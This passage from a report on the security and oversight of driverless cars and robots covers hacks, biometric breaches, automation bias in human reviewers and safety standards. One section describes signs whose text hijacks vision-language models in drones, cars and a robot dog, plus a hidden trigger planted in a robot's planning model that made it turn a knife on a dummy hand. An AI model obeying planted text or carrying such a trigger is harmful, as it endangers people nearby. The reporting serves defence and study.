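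The four cars displayed road signs to a human driver. A driverless taxi also has a detailed map, which may include a stop sign that its cameras miss. The map is less useful for temporary signs, such as those at roadworks, and Waymo's cars entered roadworks without anyone attacking them.

### Signs that a robot reads as orders

Some newer robots and experimental driving systems use models that read text as well as recognise objects, so words in front of the camera can act as instructions. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with signs that people could also read. In simulation, the signs misled a drone's object-tracking system in up to 95.5% of tests, a driving system in up to 81.8% and a drone choosing an emergency landing site in up to 72.8%. On a small real vehicle, the success rate reached at least 87%.

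A sign's colours, as well as its wording, affected whether the driving system obeyed it. The system ignored two signs telling it to go and correctly stopped for pedestrians, but it obeyed one of the signs after the researchers changed its colours. Burbano and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could test signs on the same model beforehand and knew what instructions its developers had given it. A stranger at the roadside would often lack both that access and that knowledge.

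A robot needs to follow real road signs and warning labels, so developers can't make it ignore all writing. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) uses the term "trust boundary confusion" for a system's failure to tell genuine signs from planted text.

At a 2026 security conference in Taiwan, VicOne, which sells robot security, showed a robot dog that made a heart gesture at a picture of a smiling woman. When staff covered part of the picture with a leaflet containing words about combat, the dog raised its fists, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. The dog was running a model trained to respond to such pictures, so the demonstration doesn't show how many robots on sale have the same weakness.

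An attacker could also tamper with the language model before anyone installs it. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (2026) describes a test at Binghamton University in New York in which researchers hid a trigger in the model that planned a robot's actions. When a request to cut an apple contained the trigger, the robot turned its plastic knife on a dummy hand. The researchers also built a system that checks each step of a plan in the context of earlier steps. One of them called it "reasonably accurate", which is weak assurance for a robot that could injure someone.

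### Taking over cars

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a journalist who had agreed to the test was driving it on a motorway. They got in through the internet-connected entertainment system and cut the power to the wheels. In a car park, they disabled the brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and sent owners a software update on a USB stick, while the mobile network operator blocked the route the researchers had used.

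More recent attacks have often gone through the manufacturer's servers. In 2024, Sam Curry and other researchers found that a flaw in a Kia website let them locate, unlock and start millions of cars if they knew the number plate. Kia fixed the flaw that August. Curry and a colleague later got into a portal for Subaru employees, where they could see up to a year of a car's location history and unlock or start the car. Subaru fixed the problem within a day of their report.

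Neither attack gave the researchers control of the steering or brakes, so the main dangers were theft and stalking. In April 2025, researchers from the company PCAutomotive showed that they could hack a 2020 Nissan Leaf and turn its steering wheel while the car was moving. Nissan said it would keep developing protections but declined to describe them.

### Unitree's robots

In 2025, researchers found a hidden way to remotely access the Go1, a robot dog made by Unitree, the Chinese company that also makes the G1 humanoid. Unitree called this a vulnerability and said hackers had obtained a key to another company's connection service, according to TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that a US congressman called the access route an intentional breach of national security.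 Unitree said its newer robot dog, the Go2, and its humanoids had a more secure design and were unaffected.

Five months later, researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a different flaw in those newer models. Anyone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a Go2, a G1 or two other models, and an infected robot could pass the attack to others nearby, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The researchers had contacted Unitree in May but said it stopped replying in July. They also tried to warn police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, and got no answer. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

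Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, also reported that the G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without telling its operator. According to Pandaily, Unitree replied that its robots work offline by default and, when a user connects them, send only basic data such as serial numbers and health status. An independent party could settle the disagreement by recording and decrypting the robot's traffic.

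In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published another way to take over the G1 wirelessly. He showed the attack spreading between two robots in one room, which is poor evidence of how far it would spread in a warehouse. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an intruder could spy through the robot's cameras and microphones or disable its collision detection. A G1 can injure someone by falling over, so losing collision detection is a physical danger even if the intruder only wanted the video.

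This time Unitree cooperated, fixing the flaw in its servers before Laflamme published and paying him at least $5,000. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) notes that on the day of publication nobody had publicly confirmed a fix for the robot's own software. Unitree released an update on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not tested it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

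The US communications regulator put new humanoids, four-legged robots and their parts on an import blacklist in July 2026. A Unitree salesperson said in ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* that the company already had licences for all its current models. The rule therefore blocks future robots, which may be more secure, but leaves on sale the models that researchers have already taken over.

### Vacuums and other home robots

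A researcher found that the digital certificate a Shark vacuum used to identify itself to the company's servers also let it send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same region. He bought two and used one to control the other. On models with the hardware, he could see live video, a map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. In one day he saw about 674,000 vacuums send replies linked to the command feature, but he did not attack them. Shark's manufacturer fixed the flaw on its servers in July 2026, so owners didn't have to install anything.

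Modern Robotics & A.I. also describes a new public database of security flaws. Of the 255 flaws in robots, 167 could be attacked over a network without a login or any action by the user. Only 127 of the 255, about half, had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. The database's compilers judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety. Researchers choose which robots to examine, so these shares do not show how secure a typical robot is. Unitree's robots, for example, attract attention partly because researchers can afford them.

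Attackers also need less skill than before. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) examined consumer robots, including a lawnmower, a window cleaner and a powered exoskeleton, and argue that generative AI can now do much of the work that once required expert knowledge of robot software. Several of them work for a robot security company that develops such tools, so they have an interest in the claim. It is still plausible, because the same tools have found serious flaws in ordinary software.

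### Stolen pictures and stolen faces

In 2021, hackers used an administrator's login to watch live video from about 150,000 security cameras in schools, hospitals, prisons and businesses, all supplied by the American company Verkada. The hackers said they wanted to expose how widespread surveillance had become. Better face matching or deletion of old video would not have kept them from watching the live feeds.

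Number-plate cameras have exposed drivers' data without anyone hacking them. In January 2025, the security researcher Matt Brown showed that well over a hundred Motorola plate readers in the United States were showing live video and plate records to anyone who found their internet addresses. Motorola blamed how some customers had set up their networks. That December, 404 Media reported that at least 60 cameras from Flock, whose plate readers police had used to look for a woman after an abortion, were also open to the internet. Flock said a small number of devices had been misconfigured. Researchers reported the problem in both cases, but others may already have been watching.

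Criminals have also stolen biometric data. In 2019, hackers broke into Perceptics, a contractor to US Customs and Border Protection, which had copied travellers' photographs onto its own network without permission. Government inspectors later found that the breach compromised about 184,000 facial images, at least 19 of which appeared on the dark web. The agency could protect its own systems well and still lose the pictures, because it didn't know the contractor had a copy. That year, researchers also found fingerprints and facial recognition data from Suprema, which supplies locks and entry systems, in a database that anyone could open online. They estimated it held the fingerprints of more than a million people.

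Changing a leaked password makes the old one useless, but replacing a stolen face template may not stop a thief, because the new template describes the same face. A company can replace the template by switching to different software, since templates from different systems usually aren't compatible. However, Guangcan Mai and colleagues showed in 2018 that a neural network could rebuild a face image from a template well enough to match the original person in most attempts. A thief could therefore use an image rebuilt from the old template to attack the new system, unless that system checks that a live person is in front of the camera.

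Faces are less secret than passwords because strangers can photograph them and many people post them online. A stolen database is worse than a street photograph because it may link each face to a name, an address or a criminal record. Thieves can't steal templates of passers-by that the Metropolitan Police has already deleted, but the 19 million custody photographs on the national database would be a valuable target.

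### What attackers have done so far

Most known attacks on cars have been thefts. The Home Office said in February 2025 that thieves used electronic devices in 40% of vehicle thefts in England and Wales, for example to copy the signal from a key. Criminals also fit their cars with a copy of a similar car's number plate, so that cameras read the plate correctly but police contact an innocent owner. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Copied plates and cones are much simpler than optimised stickers, and they work on machines in daily use.

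Strangers have also taken over home robots. In May 2024, people in several American cities found that someone was controlling their Ecovacs vacuums. One family in Minnesota heard theirs shout racist abuse. Ecovacs said the intruder had probably used passwords leaked from other websites. Security researchers had already warned the company about other weaknesses in its robots.

Thieves have little to gain from crashing a driverless taxi, which may explain why no attacker seems to have done so. But a terrorist or a hostile government might want to cause harm, and an extortionist might only need to show that they could stop a fleet.

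### Crash rates under attack

Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles comes from driving in which no attacker is known to have controlled the cars' software. It reflects dangerous situations that the cars met by chance. If the software misread one junction in 10,000, the flaw would hardly affect the average, but an attacker who discovered it could recreate the same conditions at the city's busiest junction.

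Years without an attack are also weak evidence about the risk of a rare attack on the whole fleet. If there were a 5% chance each year that someone would take over a company's cars, there would still be a 77% chance of no attack in five years. The harm could come all at once, as it can when a shared fault disables many cars. Human-driven cars can be attacked too, as the Jeep and the Leaf showed, so a fair comparison should consider attacks on both. However, a driverless taxi has no driver who could try to brake.

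### Defences and UN Regulation 155

A manufacturer can sign its software updates with a digital signature that only its secret key can produce, and the car or robot then refuses software without a valid one. This stops a stranger from installing altered software, but it does little if the attacker has stolen the key or can send ordinary commands through the manufacturer's servers, as with Kia and Subaru. Each robot should also have its own keys, so that keys extracted from one don't work on the others.

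Separating a car's networks limits what an intruder can reach. If the entertainment system can't send commands to the brakes, someone who breaks into it can't use it to stop the car. Complete separation is difficult because cars need to receive updates and some commands from outside. Engineers therefore put a gateway between the networks that passes only permitted messages, and this gateway must itself be secure.

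Using several kinds of sensor makes deception harder, because an attacker has to fool them all at once. If a misleading pattern hides a pedestrian from a camera, lidar can still detect the person. But lidar generally can't read the words on a sign, and two cameras running the same model may make the same mistake.

Disclosure programmes give researchers a way to report flaws privately and often pay them. The two takeovers of Unitree robots show how this can help. In 2025 the researchers published before owners had a fix, because the company had stopped answering them. In 2026 the company had already blocked one step the takeover needed by the time Laflamme published.

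UN Regulation 155 makes many such measures compulsory for car manufacturers in countries that apply it. It has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) requires manufacturers to show that they have a system for managing security risks during a vehicle's development, production and later life. An approval authority certifies this system for up to three years.

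Before a vehicle type is approved, the manufacturer must also assess its risks, protect against them and test the protections. The authority or its technical service checks the documents, tests a sample of the protections and must refuse approval if the risk assessment or testing is inadequate. After sale, manufacturers must monitor for attacks and report at least once a year. The authority can withdraw a certificate if they don't.

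The regulation has a long annex of threats and remedies, including secure updates, access controls and checks that messages are genuine. It suggests comparing data from different sources to detect manipulation. The annex does not list altered road signs, although manufacturers must consider any other relevant risk. An authority could therefore ask about stickers or misleading text, but the regulation gives it no test to apply and sets no limit on how often such attacks may succeed.

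Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval, and they have to manage the risks from their suppliers, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The United States does not apply the regulation, so Waymo's American taxis don't need this approval. The regulation also doesn't cover humanoids or vacuum cleaners. A separate regulation will require the control systems of machinery sold in the European Union, including robots, to avoid creating hazards even when someone maliciously interferes with them. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026* (2026).

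## Does a human in the loop catch the machine's mistakes?

People who check a machine's output catch some of its mistakes, but they miss many and sometimes add their own. Police forces and companies still rely heavily on these checks. British police say an officer looks at every face match before anyone acts on it, Uber put a safety driver in its test cars, and Waymo's taxis can contact remote assistants for help.

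Human review can only work if the reviewer has time to look before the decision takes effect. The reviewer also needs independent information, because someone who sees only the machine's evidence may repeat its error. Judging that evidence takes competence, which is rarer in face matching than most people think. The reviewer must also be free to disagree, and loses that freedom if managers treat each rejected match as a missed arrest.

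### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by putting students in a simple flight simulator. Some had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions but occasionally failed. All the students could see instruments that they knew were accurate. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65% of the time.

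The effect also appears when people compare faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some first saw a judgment of "same person" or "different people", attributed to a computer or another person. These judgments shifted their ratings by a full step on the response scale, and the effect was the same for both sources.

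Volunteers who saw labels distinguished matching pairs of faces from non-matching ones as well as volunteers who saw none. But the labels changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces a match. In effect, they required less when a pair was labelled "same person."

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a checker's impression of resemblance varies around 0 for pictures of different people and around 2 for pictures of the same person, with a standard deviation of 1, and the checker accepts any pair above $c$. The share of the machine's false matches that the checker rejects is

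$$\Phi(c)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $c$ at 1, the checker rejects 84% of false matches. If the machine's label lowers $c$ to 0.5, the checker rejects only 69%, so nearly twice as many false matches get through.

Checking the results of a retrospective search is harder still, because the software has already picked out the most similar faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White and colleagues (2015) tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, so daily use doesn't seem to build the skill. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, did better by 20 percentage points.

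### When errors are rare

People also become less vigilant when there is rarely anything to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows how many errors a checker would miss if a machine's mistakes were as common and as hard to spot as those tools.

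| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed | Undetected errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

In this example, a more accurate machine would make the checker worse at catching errors, but the two together would still let fewer errors through. A company that improves its software therefore shouldn't assume that its checkers will keep catching the same share of errors. In London, about one in 200 live facial recognition alerts was false, so officers get very little practice at rejecting false alerts.

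Some of these misses are slips that people notice a moment too late. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, largely removed the effect by letting volunteers take back an answer. In later experiments with harder pictures, many misses remained. To reduce misses, airports also use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Police could do the same with known false matches to keep operators alert and measure how many they catch.

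### Tempe, 2018

A test car can still hit someone when its safety driver has a clear view of the road and a working brake pedal. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. According to the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and kept discarding its earlier record of her movement.

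About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and relied on the driver to step in. But the car didn't alert the driver until that second had passed, 0.2 seconds before the impact. She had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

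At about 44 mph, the car covered roughly 110 metres in those 5.6 seconds. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have needed a little under 60 metres to stop. It was dark, so a person might have seen Herzberg later than the sensors did, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash. The car's warning came too late for a driver to react to it.

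The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak supervision as a contributing one. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one in late 2017. It had video of its drivers but rarely checked whether they were paying attention. The driver had a better view than any remote assistant and full authority to brake, but Uber had assigned her to watch a machine that usually needs no help, a task people do badly.

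### Taking back the wheel at 70 mph

At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must take over when the car asks. While they do so, a car travelling at speed $v$ covers a distance of

$$d=vt$$

where $t$ is the time they take. At 70 mph, $v$ is 31.3 metres per second. The times in the table's first row come from Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The other rows come from Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, for which 26 people in a simulator took back control without any emergency.

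| Situation | Time | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Average across 129 studies | 2.7 seconds | 85 metres |
| Median driver with nothing else to do | 4.6 seconds | 143 metres |
| Median driver who was reading | 6.1 seconds | 190 metres |
| Slowest driver | 25.8 seconds | 806 metres |

The slowest driver had no reason to hurry and would probably respond faster in an emergency. But a driver who has grabbed the wheel may not yet understand the traffic. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers needed around 40 seconds to steer steadily again, which is 1.25 kilometres at 70 mph. A request to take over ten seconds before a closed lane gives many people enough time to take the wheel, but perhaps not enough to drive well.

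### Austin, 2026

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading children, but then passed it after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, at 7.55 am. CNA's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* reports that other vehicles then drove past the bus, which prompted the car to contact the assistant.

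A Waymo car sent a human assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The Waymo drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles, and there was no crash.

The car was standing still in clear weather, so the assistant should have had time to look again. The NTSB's preliminary findings don't explain the wrong answer, which may have resulted from a poor picture, too many requests or too little training. The NTSB expected its wider inquiry into Waymo and Austin's school buses to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

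The five drivers show that people are an imperfect standard too. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. But the five drivers also made the Waymo's decision worse, because their passing led a correctly stopped car to send an unnecessary query.

Waymo could reduce this risk by requiring both the software and the human assistant to agree before a car stopped near a school bus moves. If each wrongly judged the bus's signals to be off once in 100 times, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. The real benefit would be smaller, because an unclear camera image could mislead both. Cars would also block traffic more often.

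### What New York police require

The New York Police Department has unusually detailed checks for retrospective searches. Under its *Facial Recognition* (2026), a trained analyst compares the unknown person's features, such as ears, hairline and scars, with those of each candidate. Other analysts review a possible match, and a supervisor gives final approval. The detective who requested the search must also check the candidate's background and find other evidence before making an arrest.

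On paper, this provides competence and independent information. In November 2026, New York City's Department of Investigation reported how the checks worked in practice. It found that the main face-matching unit ran about 26,000 analyses in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*. It also found that about 33% of the searches that the separate Intelligence Division recorded in 2024 and 2025 had no supervisory review. These figures don't show how many of the main unit's searches lacked review, because the 33% covers only the Intelligence Division.

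The inspectors also found that police units failed to document peer reviews, so nobody can confirm whether analysts carried them out. The inspectors acknowledged that the department's written rules on supervision were ambiguous. The department says it has since moved the Intelligence Division's searches into one centre and put requests into a central record system.

Senior officers also have to approve any search of photographs held outside the department. Logs from October 2023 to October 2025 contain 98 approved requests, no refusals and little explanation of why officers approved them. The logs provide no evidence that the approvers felt free to refuse, though all 98 requests may have deserved approval, or refusals may have gone unrecorded.

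When one police unit finds no match, another can also search again and produce one. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, alleged that an intelligence unit was doing this after the main unit's searches had failed. Repeated searches give the software more chances to return an innocent person. Police arrested one of the society's clients, Trevis Williams, in April 2025, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and he said the man who committed the offence was 5 feet 6 inches. Height is a useful independent check because face-matching software doesn't measure it.

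### What British investigators understand

Less experienced British investigators don't always understand that a match is only a lead, which they have to back up with other evidence, according to *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a summary by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, of its November 2026 report.

In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the national database, about a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as evidence of identification, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Nearly two thirds couldn't recall any facial recognition training in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users answered. They may have been more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so the survey may overstate how well police understand it.

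Inspectors found only a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Big Brother Watch put more weight on the finding that some officers had treated the software's scores as entirely accurate. It is hard to know how common the problem is, because most forces don't do the audits that would reveal it. The figures in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* add up to the 43 forces in England and Wales:

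| Audit of search records | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who couldn't access the database | 2 |

Training is also a weakness in live facial recognition. The UK's data protection regulator found that the Metropolitan Police doesn't refresh its officers' training or officially record who has completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The regulator still rated the force's overall assurance as "reasonable".

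### Alerts that officers rejected

In live facial recognition, officers can check a match by comparing the camera image with the watchlist photo, watching the person and asking for a name or documents. The best public evidence on how officers use these checks comes from the *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition* (2019), by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, who observed six deployments and analysed 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 matches as not credible and decided to act on the other 26. They lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 had been wrongly matched.

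Officers caught at most about half of the false matches (16 of 30, if all 16 matches they rejected were wrong), leaving aside the four people they lost. That is a substantial benefit, because police might otherwise have tried to stop those 16 people too. But officers also approved 14 wrong matches, and Fussey and Murray observed that officers tended to assume they should act on an alert. In the more recent London figures, officers didn't stop four of the ten people whom cameras wrongly flagged, perhaps because they spotted the errors.

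Human judgement can also improve accuracy a lot when it is independent of the machine. Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, had 57 forensic examiners rate 20 difficult pairs of faces without seeing an algorithm's answers. Combining one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's score gave more accurate results than combining two examiners' ratings. Police can't hide from an operator that software chose a candidate, but they could hide the score and ranking until the operator has recorded a judgement.

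### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the policy scholar Ben Green reviews 41 policies and concludes that most of the evidence shows people can't reliably correct an algorithm's errors and biases. He adds that oversight rules can create a false sense of security. An agency may adopt a flawed system because a person will check it, and the vendor and policymakers then face less accountability when it fails. Green would instead require agencies to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that people can do the proposed checks, and to get public approval before using it.

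Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are unreliable but argues that institutions should therefore be designed on the assumption that they will fail. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that oversight can be effective if the overseer has enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. Both dispute how far Green's evidence counts against oversight that an agency has designed more carefully, but they leave most of the evidence itself unchallenged.

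Much of Green's evidence comes from predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. An officer can check a claim that the man in a picture is Alvi Choudhury by asking where Choudhury was that day. Green's pessimism is therefore less convincing for face matches, provided the officer looks for other evidence. It fits supervised driving well, because a bored driver may have only a second or two to notice a mistake.

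### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Under Article 14, they should also remain aware of automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded from earlier experiments that training and instructions can't prevent the bias, and that it affects experts and teams too.

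Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes searching a crowd for faces on a watchlist. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities, the most likely users of such systems, if they consider it disproportionate.

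If a first reviewer approves a share $m_1$ of wrong matches, and a second approves a share $m_2$ of the wrong matches that the first let through, the share that gets past both is

$$m_1m_2$$

Suppose two reviewers would each approve 30% of wrong face matches when working alone. If their errors are independent, 9% get past both. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and therefore accepts 80% of the wrong matches the first approved, 24% get through, which is only slightly better than the 30% with one reviewer. Hiding the first decision from the second reviewer should prevent some of this, but two people looking at the same two faces can still make the same mistake.

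The Act deals with competence most directly, since it also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with suitable training and authority. It gives overseers the power to disagree with the system, but it can't stop a manager from penalising them for doing so. It doesn't require the two reviewers to have any evidence apart from the pictures or set a minimum time for the check, so two officers who each glance at a handset for a few seconds might satisfy the rule.

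## How safe is safe enough, and how much testing would show it?

Regulators and engineers have proposed several safety standards for driverless cars, from being safer than the average driver to leaving no group of road users worse off. A car can meet one standard and fail another. All are hard to check before release, because deaths are so rare per mile that test driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles to show a car is no deadlier than a human driver.

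### Four standards for a car

The least demanding standard, which engineers call a positive risk balance, is that driverless cars cause less harm in total than average human drivers. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace it to a German ethics commission, which concluded in 2017 that governments shouldn't license automated cars unless the cars were expected to reduce harm compared with human driving. A car could meet this standard and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

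Britain has chosen a higher standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten draft principles, most of them about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The draft sets no numerical target. The department argues that early fleets will be too small to show statistically whether they have met one, and that crash figures are available only after a car is on the road. Parliament must still approve the final version, according to the trade body techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, which supports using behaviours instead of numbers.

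Officials can test how a car behaves before they authorise it, but they can't test its death rate that early. However, the department assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. This is reasonable for people, since a learner who stops properly for several school buses will almost certainly stop for the next, but it is less reliable for software. Some of Waymo's cars stopped correctly for school buses and then drove on too soon.

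A third standard comes from British workplace safety law, which requires employers to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable". They must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than the reduction in risk is worth. A car ten times safer than a human driver could fail this test if its maker had ignored a cheap repair. The standard also needs an upper limit, because some risks are intolerable even if reducing them is expensive. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested a limit of one death a year per 10,000 members of the public exposed to an industrial hazard. Traffic kills about 40,000 of some 340 million Americans a year, or one in 8,500, so human driving would slightly exceed that limit.

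The fourth standard is that no group of road users should face more risk than before, even if total harm falls. Under the weaker British draft, cars should avoid only a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, also object that the draft has cars "seek to" minimise risk instead of requiring them to do so.

The table shows invented figures for deaths in one country if all its cars had average drivers, careful drivers or no drivers.

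| People killed in a year | Average drivers | Careful drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| In cars | 70 | 45 | 35 |
| On foot | 20 | 14 | 28 |
| On bicycles | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 70 |

The driverless cars kill 30% fewer people than average drivers do, so they pass the first standard. They fail the second because they kill five more people than careful drivers would, and the fourth because they kill 40% more pedestrians than average drivers do. If the cars could save ten pedestrians a year by slowing down near crossings, and this would add a minute to each trip, they would probably also fail the third standard until their makers made that change.

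With the change, the cars would kill 60 people a year, 18 of them pedestrians. No group would be worse off than with average drivers, but pedestrians would still be worse off than with careful ones. A rule that protects groups therefore needs a stated baseline. The British principle on groups lacks one, although another British principle is that comparisons with human drivers should use people who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding.

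The fourth standard, applied strictly, could block a car that saves many lives. Koopman and Widen quote another researcher's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians. They also imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. Few people would accept that, partly because such a clear pattern suggests that engineers could remove it. The standard is easiest to defend in cases like this, where a design change could protect the group with little burden on everyone else. It is harder to apply to very small groups, because some will seem worse off by chance.

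### Should driverless cars come early or late?

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, compared letting people buy driverless cars as soon as they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast the cars improve and how fast people buy them. Early release saved more lives in the long term in every scenario, and in the short term in most of them.

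RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the second, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and save 580,000. The first group of cars has 20 more years to save lives, and Kalra and Groves expect cars to improve faster when more of them are on the road.

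The comparison depends heavily on that 20-year gap. A regulator who demands more evidence might delay a car by two years, and far fewer people would die as a result of that delay. Cars may also improve without mass sales. Waymo's injury-crash rate is far more than 10% below that of human drivers, and Waymo reached that rate with a few thousand taxis in selected cities. RAND's own scenario tool, *Enemy of Good* (2017), describes the forces that shape such projections as "deeply uncertain".

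Kalra's spouse co-founded Nuro, which develops driverless vehicles. RAND says that neither he nor his companies influenced the study. Kalra thought the right moment for release was probably somewhere between the two policies, because a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry.

Critics also object that early release imposes risk on bystanders who never agreed to it. Koopman and Widen describe this as a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones. Pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, and if the new cars are safer for everyone, nobody bears extra risk. The objection is much stronger if the first cars are worse than human drivers and the promised benefit comes decades later. It also applies if the cars are safer on average but more dangerous for pedestrians.

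Even a safer fleet would kill some people who would otherwise have lived. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so a 10% reduction would have spared 3,700. Nobody could tell who had been spared, but the people killed by driverless cars would be known, as would their families. This affects what the public will accept, even though fewer people would die overall. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, quote a former head of Volkswagen who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the current total, would be a disaster.

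A more basic problem with the early-release policy is that nobody could tell in advance whether a car was 10% safer. Kalra acknowledged this, and had calculated the year before how many miles of driving it would take to find out.

### How many miles without a death?

If a car kills $r$ people per mile on average, the chance that it drives $n$ miles without killing anyone is

$$(1-r)^n\approx e^{-rn}$$

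Testers who want confidence $C$ that the true rate is below $r$ need a run so long that a car with rate $r$ would complete it without a death only $1-C$ of the time. Setting $e^{-rn}$ equal to $1-C$ gives

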